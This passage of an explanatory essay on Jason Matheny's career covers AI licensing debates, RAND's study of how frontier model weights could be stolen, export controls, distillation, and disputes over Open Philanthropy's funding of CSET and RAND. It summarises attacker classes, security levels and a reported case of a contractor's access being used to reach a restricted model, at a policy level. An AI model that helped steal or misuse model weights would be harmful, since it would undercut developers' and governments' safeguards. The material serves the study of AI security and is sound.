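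Licensing had other critics at the hearing. Representative Zoe Lofgren found it daunting to license systems that even their creators don't fully understand, and leaned towards registration. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher at Harvard, worried that heavy rules would stop students from experimenting. A size threshold like Matheny's addresses Chowdhury's worry but not Lofgren's, because a regulator would still have to decide what counts as safe.

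### RAND's study of how to protect weights

Matheny's testimony did not examine how much security would be enough to prevent the theft he feared. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, is the most detailed public attempt to answer that question. Matheny co-wrote an interim version in 2023. He is not an author of the 2024 report, but its authors thank him among the people who helped with editing, reviewing and strategic thinking.

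One reason to concentrate on weights is that stealing them would spare a thief the expense of training a model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, but running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. Weights are also easier to guard than ideas. They fill terabytes, so a large unauthorised copy is easier to notice, whereas an engineer can memorise a model's design. But a commercial model must stay online for its customers, which limits how far a company can isolate it.

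The RAND team interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, six were government security specialists, and the rest included security professionals from industry and experts on insider threats. The team used these interviews and published sources to list 38 distinct ways to steal model weights. It included a method if there was evidence that someone had used it against a real system, if most experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public.

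The team then sorted attackers into five classes and estimated how feasible each route would be for each class. It defined five security levels to match:

| Security level | Attackers that the protection should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state cyber agencies |
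| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Nevo and colleagues advise companies to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and to cut the number of people who can reach them. Most staff can use a model through an interface that doesn't let them copy it. The researchers also recommend insider-threat programmes, several layers of defence and outside red teams that imitate serious attackers. Protection against the most capable states would take much larger investments, and the researchers urge companies to start at once.

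The feasibility scores are rough averages of expert opinion. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attack routes, and the team encouraged them to focus on estimates they thought were wrong. The experts sometimes disagreed sharply. The list of routes has firmer support, because much of it comes from past attacks. At least one leading model had also leaked irreversibly by 2024, though a leak is different from theft by a foreign state.

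Nevo told VentureBeat, in *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, that models could plausibly become significant for national security within two years. That was a good forecast. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of its new model Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability.

### Weight security in 2026

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts the security of frontier AI companies at roughly SL3, enough to disrupt criminal syndicates and insiders but not states. Anthropic similarly said in 2025 that its security standard at the time, ASL-3, gave strong protection against most attackers but did not cover state programmes that specifically target the company.

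AI companies' plans for stopping states from stealing model weights have been limited. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, the blog AI Lab Watch noted that only Anthropic said it wanted to protect its weights from states. Anthropic intended to do so under a later standard, ASL-4, but the blog called this promise hard to believe without a detailed plan. Google DeepMind's plans went only as far as SL4. Outside specialists were still working out what SL5 requires in May 2026, when Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the first revision of a standard for AI data centres.

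According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about the company's technology. The essay treats a recent cluster of incidents at Anthropic as more concerning. Perhaps the most significant was in April 2026, when an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic began its limited release.

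The OpenAI hacker took information and the group in the April Anthropic case gained access to a model, so neither case shows how well the companies guard their weights. The Anthropic case is a reminder that people can misuse a model without stealing it if they get someone else's access.

Even if a developer protected its weights perfectly, the knowledge of how to build them could still leak. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the 2024 framework to the techniques that make models better, and lists 44 ways they could leak. Some could be explained in a short conversation. RAND judges that protecting these insights is harder than protecting weights but manageable, and that most frontier developers may already follow the practices its lower security levels require.

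### Distillation and the record of export controls

A company can also copy much of a model's ability without its weights by distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger model's answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models. Better weight security would not stop distillation, but customer screening of the kind Matheny proposed might catch some of it, because the copier has to use the model many times.

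Distillation also makes it harder to judge whether export controls have worked. Matheny claimed only that the October 2022 controls could delay China's access to high-performance computing. Chinese models have since narrowed the gap with American ones. If most of that progress came from distillation, the controls may have limited computing power as intended while Chinese companies found another way to catch up. If it came mainly from the companies' own research, the chip shortage held them back less than supporters of the controls expected.

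Chinese companies also rented Nvidia chips they could not import, using them remotely in data centres outside China. The original controls did not prevent this. Matheny's 2023 proposal to screen every cloud customer before large training runs would have covered some of that use.

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the bans on shipments of advanced chips. His remark is some evidence for Matheny's claim that the controls delay Chinese developers, though it comes from only one executive and does not show how long the delay was.

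Export controls can backfire in the long run. Dewey Murdick, then CSET's executive director, told the House Science Committee in June 2023 that American restrictions on satellite technology had led Japan and European countries to develop alternatives free of US rules and take market share. He argued that controls work only if allies apply them together and governments keep checking the results.

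## The institutions Matheny built and led, and the dispute over their funding and influence

Matheny helped choose which new technologies the intelligence agencies would fund years before he warned Congress about stolen models. At IARPA, CSET, the White House and RAND, he had a budget and staff to act on his views. His time in these roles also drew criticism, because one foundation paid for nearly all of CSET's early work and part of RAND's work on AI.

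### IARPA's AI programs

IARPA has no researchers of its own. It pays outside teams to compete on the same problem and stops funding the ones that fall behind. In a Harvard talk, the Belfer Center's *The Public Policy Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny said that it funded more than 500 universities, companies and laboratories, and that most of the work was unclassified. He described these AI programs, among others:

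| Program | Aim |
|---|---|
| Babel and MATERIAL | Recognise speech and translate text in any language |
| Finder | Work out where someone took a photograph from the skyline, buildings and plants |
| Aladdin | Find terrorist videos that nobody has labelled |
| Mercury | Forecast military mobilisation and terrorism from intercepted messages |
| CAUSE | Forecast cyberattacks from hacker forums and malware prices |
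| MICrONS | Learn how animal brains manage with so few examples |
| HECTOR | Answer questions from encrypted data without revealing personal details |

Matheny inherited part of this portfolio. According to Route Fifty's *Machine learning* (2018), most of IARPA's first programs were already in machine learning. Matheny, himself the agency's director, said the language programs had cut the time needed to train a system from between nine and twelve months to a week. In The Cipher Brief's *Getting the Intelligence Edge with High Risk, High Payoff Research*, he also volunteered that IARPA had tried to forecast financial events and could not beat the markets, an attempt he called "hubris on my part".

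He openly questioned using these tools for the most serious decisions. Changing a few pixels could make an image classifier mistake a tank for a school bus, and he wanted developers to fix such weaknesses before anyone relied on machine learning for high-stakes analysis. AFCEA's *Seeing Is Believing For Artificial Intelligence* reports that IARPA required its warning systems to explain their results because analysts would not trust them otherwise.

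At Harvard, Matheny said he worried less about "Skynet and Terminator" than about badly specified software running weapons, power grids or financial markets. His main example was Perimeter, a highly automated Russian system designed to launch a nuclear counterattack. People had kept past false alarms from becoming wars by noticing that the data made no sense, and he wanted a person to remain in that role.

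### Planning for theft

Agencies like IARPA traditionally judge a proposal by the Heilmeier questions, a short list that covers what a project is trying to do, why it should work, what it will cost and how anyone will know whether it has succeeded. Matheny thought the list neglected what rivals would do in response. While he was director, IARPA added further questions, which he described to Statecraft:

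- How long would a major rival take to turn the technology into a weapon after learning of it? How long would a well-funded terrorist group take?
- If someone leaked, stole or copied it, would we regret having developed it?
- How might foreign intelligence services misread the program?
- Can we build defences first, or at the same time?
- Can we make the technology harder to steal, copy or mass-produce?
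- Which red teams could help answer these questions?

Matheny suggested assuming at least a 10% chance that someone will steal any given classified technology. At that probability, an invention has a negative expected value if it would do more than ten times as much harm in a rival's hands as good in America's. He thought officials underestimate the risk of theft because guards, gates and special rooms make secrets feel safer than they are. His later argument about model weights follows the same reasoning.

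These questions depend on people judging their own projects honestly. Matheny acknowledged that nobody wants to find flaws in something they have spent years building, and said that agencies like IARPA rarely appoint anyone to play the enemy. He didn't give Statecraft an example of a program that IARPA dropped because of the answers, so it is hard to tell how much difference the questions made.

He also commissioned a study from Greg Allen and Taniel Chan at Harvard, which Defense & Aerospace Report's *Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs* (2017) describes. They proposed three goals for policy on AI and national security: keeping America's technological lead, supporting peaceful and commercial use, and reducing catastrophic risk. They examined four earlier technologies and found that safety improved when the government created formal safety organisations with enough money,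 skilled staff and authority. The Belfer Center summary recommends considering such a body for AI. The government opened one, the AI Safety Institute, in late 2023, but by then many other people had called for one.

### CSET's money and early work

CSET began in January 2019 with $55 million over five years from Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025. The grantmaker's main funders are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists two further grants in 2021, which brought the total to nearly $102 million.

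Open Philanthropy expected governments to make important decisions about AI and wanted them to have good advice. It valued Matheny's combination of government experience and concern about new technologies, and said it would reconsider its support if he left. It also acknowledged that useful advice might not yet be possible, and that drawing attention to AI and security might lead to premature and harmful regulation.

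Open Philanthropy was also concerned that national security officials cared too much about technological superiority, which does not prevent accidents and can encourage arms races. CSET nevertheless became closely associated with keeping America ahead of China. Its researchers Saif Khan and Alexander Mann argued in 2020 that advanced AI chips were essential to developing AI affordably, and that the United States and its allies dominated their production. Other CSET researchers found that most foreign students who earned AI doctorates in America stayed there to work. Chip controls and easier immigration both help preserve America's lead, though people who fear an arms race may welcome easier immigration more than chip controls.

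CSET relied on public sources to assess China's AI. Its founding team included William Hannas, formerly the lead analyst of Chinese science and technology at the CIA's open-source centre. While at IARPA, Matheny told The Cipher Brief that open-source intelligence cost less than a tenth as much as classified intelligence per citation in official reports. Citations measure how much officials use a source rather than its accuracy, but the low cost made public sources a sensible choice for a university centre without access to classified material.

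CSET also sought support from both parties. It worked on the Bipartisan Policy Center's *AI National Security* in consultation with Representatives Robin Kelly, a Democrat, and Will Hurd, a Republican.

### The AI commission and the White House

While running CSET, Matheny was one of fifteen commissioners on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. In its March 2021 final report, the commission advised the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chip manufacturing and to work with allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. It also recommended green cards for everyone who earns a doctorate in science or engineering at an American university. Congress approved large subsidies for chip factories in 2022 but did not adopt the green-card proposal.

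He joined the White House the same month. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) uses released government records to show that he hired Ben Buchanan, the head of CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, to help shape the administration's AI policy. Buchanan later played a prominent part in restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Khan and another CSET researcher, Tarun Chhabra, also joined the National Security Council staff under Biden.

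This is the clearest path from CSET to government policy, but it reveals little about Matheny's own part in the chip controls. He left four months before the government issued them in October 2022, and the Examiner's evidence connects him to Buchanan's hiring rather than to any decision about chips.

Critics see a conflict of interest in the arrangement. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic, which later urged the Trump administration to keep export controls. But CSET's first and largest grant came two years before Anthropic existed. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary while he was in government, and the federal government reimbursed the university each month, so Open Philanthropy did not ultimately pay for his White House work. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior staff.

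The Examiner itself notes that donors often support people who already agree with them. That seems likely in Matheny's case, since he was writing about extinction more than a decade before CSET's first grant. Funding can still affect policy without changing anyone's mind, by helping some experts more than others reach the jobs from which governments recruit.

### Advice on working in government

Matheny has long encouraged people to take government jobs. Matheny (2017) gave a talk on how effective altruists could have an impact by entering government. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and many of its members work on catastrophic risks. He has also recommended working for government contractors or think tanks.

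At Harvard he advised students to learn policy and machine learning, because far too few people understood both. He suggested working in Congress, the White House science and budget offices, AI companies or think tanks.

He later gave Statecraft a rule for choosing a problem: if a few days of searching turn up nobody working on it, it is probably neglected. He considers neglect a sign that a problem may be easier to solve, since popular problems that remain unsolved are probably hard. The inference is reasonable but can mislead, because people also neglect problems they have found to be hopeless.

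His other advice was to be kind. Policies take years to show results and it is hard to tell who contributed what, so careers depend heavily on trust. He told Schneider that some interview panels at RAND ask candidates for long-term work how they think about compassion for future generations.

### RAND's growth in AI policy

When Matheny took over RAND in 2022, he told RAND's interviewer that he hoped to be remembered for cutting the risk of human extinction by 0.00000001 percent or more. A 0.00000001 percent reduction would be worth 1.6 million life-years by the arithmetic of his 2007 paper.

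A year later RAND had nearly 2,000 employees and more than $350 million in annual revenue, and was recruiting for a technology and security fellowship whose members could choose how to spend about 80% of their time. Open Philanthropy gave RAND several gifts to spend at Matheny's discretion. Politico reported the first two in October 2023, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The others appear in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* and *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)*.

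| Date | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Research on risks from advanced AI |
| May 2023 | $10 million | Biosecurity |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Policy training, RAND's graduate school, a China research centre and a research fund |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Policy training and a research fund |

The 2023 gifts total $26 million. That equals only about 7% of RAND's revenue in a year, but it is a lot of money for a new field, and few think-tank leaders have that much to spend as they see fit.

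RAND's AI research since then includes the 2024 report on protecting model weights, the 2025 paper on AI and biological weapons, and the 2026 study of algorithmic secrets. In 2025, RAND researchers Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon also studied human extinction, the subject of Matheny's 2007 paper. They examined how AI might cause it through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. They could not rule out extinction by these means, but concluded that it would be very hard to achieve and would probably require an AI system that was trying to cause it.

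### RAND and Biden's executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs, how they protected the weights and what their red teams had found. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidelines for safety testing. Many of these measures resembled what Matheny had asked Congress for that spring. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

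In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had helped to write the order. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* summarises the Politico article as saying that RAND researchers were key influences on the order's requirements. In a letter to Matheny published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz recounted Politico's reporting that RAND staff, including its senior information scientist, gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section on AI safety. A RAND spokesperson described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. Matheny had said days before the signing that RAND had assisted.

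The dispute is therefore over the extent of RAND's involvement. Cruz added that the order included all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, the RAND scientist, had made to a Senate panel. But Alstott testified only six weeks before the signing, when the White House was probably well into drafting the order. The match shows that RAND and the White House agreed on the measures, but it doesn't establish who thought of them first.

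Cruz's letter is also a partisan document. He presented the order as part of a plan to censor Americans, although the reporting rules dealt mainly with training, security and testing.

### Matheny's seat on Anthropic's trust

While RAND was advising on the order, Matheny also held a position overseeing Anthropic, a company the order would regulate. In September 2023 he became one of the first five trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trustees would have no financial stake in the company and would gain the power to elect a majority of its board within four years. Their task was to make sure Anthropic balanced its investors' interests against the public's. Large enough majorities of stockholders could still change the trust without the trustees' consent.

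RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday told Politico that RAND had reviewed the appointment for conflicts of interest, and called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee". That answers the suspicion that he stood to make money, but it was still a problem that he had duties to one AI company while RAND was helping to write rules for all of them.

Matheny resigned that December. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* reproduces Anthropic's explanation that he wanted to preempt any conflict with RAND's policy work. Nine months later, Cruz's letter wrongly described him as still a trustee.

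### Who gains, and which harms get attention

Politico's October article also reported that Open Philanthropy had funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, including RAND and CSET. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called it a conflict of interest for such fellows to work on laws that could affect their funders. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, who had earlier worked on immigration at CSET, replied that the program did not pursue particular policies or require any belief about long-term AI risk.

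The article also described an April 2023 email in which Alstott circulated a proposal for licensing advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff members from both parties, and he asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. Hiday said Alstott made the request because the proposal was not yet final. The secrecy still made it harder for opponents to respond to a proposal that people in Congress were already reading.

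Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that only a few companies could afford to meet licensing rules, which would protect them from competition. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson replied that rules for frontier models would burden the richest companies and leave smaller developers alone. Whether licensing would protect the leading companies depends on where the government sets the threshold. A high threshold spares most small companies at first, but makes it harder for any of them to grow into a rival of the leaders. Among the companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI supported licensing, while Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

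Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, feared that attention to human extinction would distract Congress from harms AI was already causing, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Venkatasubramanian thought Congress might act on AI only once before losing interest. Hiday answered that analysts could and should study catastrophic risks alongside other effects.

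Biden's order fits Hiday's view better because it also covered discrimination, workers' rights, consumer protection and privacy. The order is weaker evidence about Congress, where bills compete for limited time and where Venkatasubramanian expected the problem to arise.

Hiday also said that RAND's rules prevent funders from influencing its findings. RAND's January 2024 experiment on biological attacks gives that some support, since it was published after the largest gifts had arrived and its reassuring result did little to help anyone trying to raise alarm. But the critics objected mainly to the choice of subjects. Matheny told Schneider that RAND's sponsors "own the question" while RAND owns the results, but the Open Philanthropy gifts left much of the choice of questions to Matheny, whose priorities the funder already knew and shared.

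Members of Congress also questioned the quality of AI safety research. On 14 December 2023, six members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST about its plans to fund outside groups through the new AI Safety Institute. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) quotes their complaint that findings in the field were "often self-referential" and had not been improved through expert criticism. They wanted NIST to require scientific merit and openness, and asked for a briefing on how it would award grants. In Nextgov's account, they criticised the field as a whole rather than RAND, and praised NIST's work on trustworthy AI.
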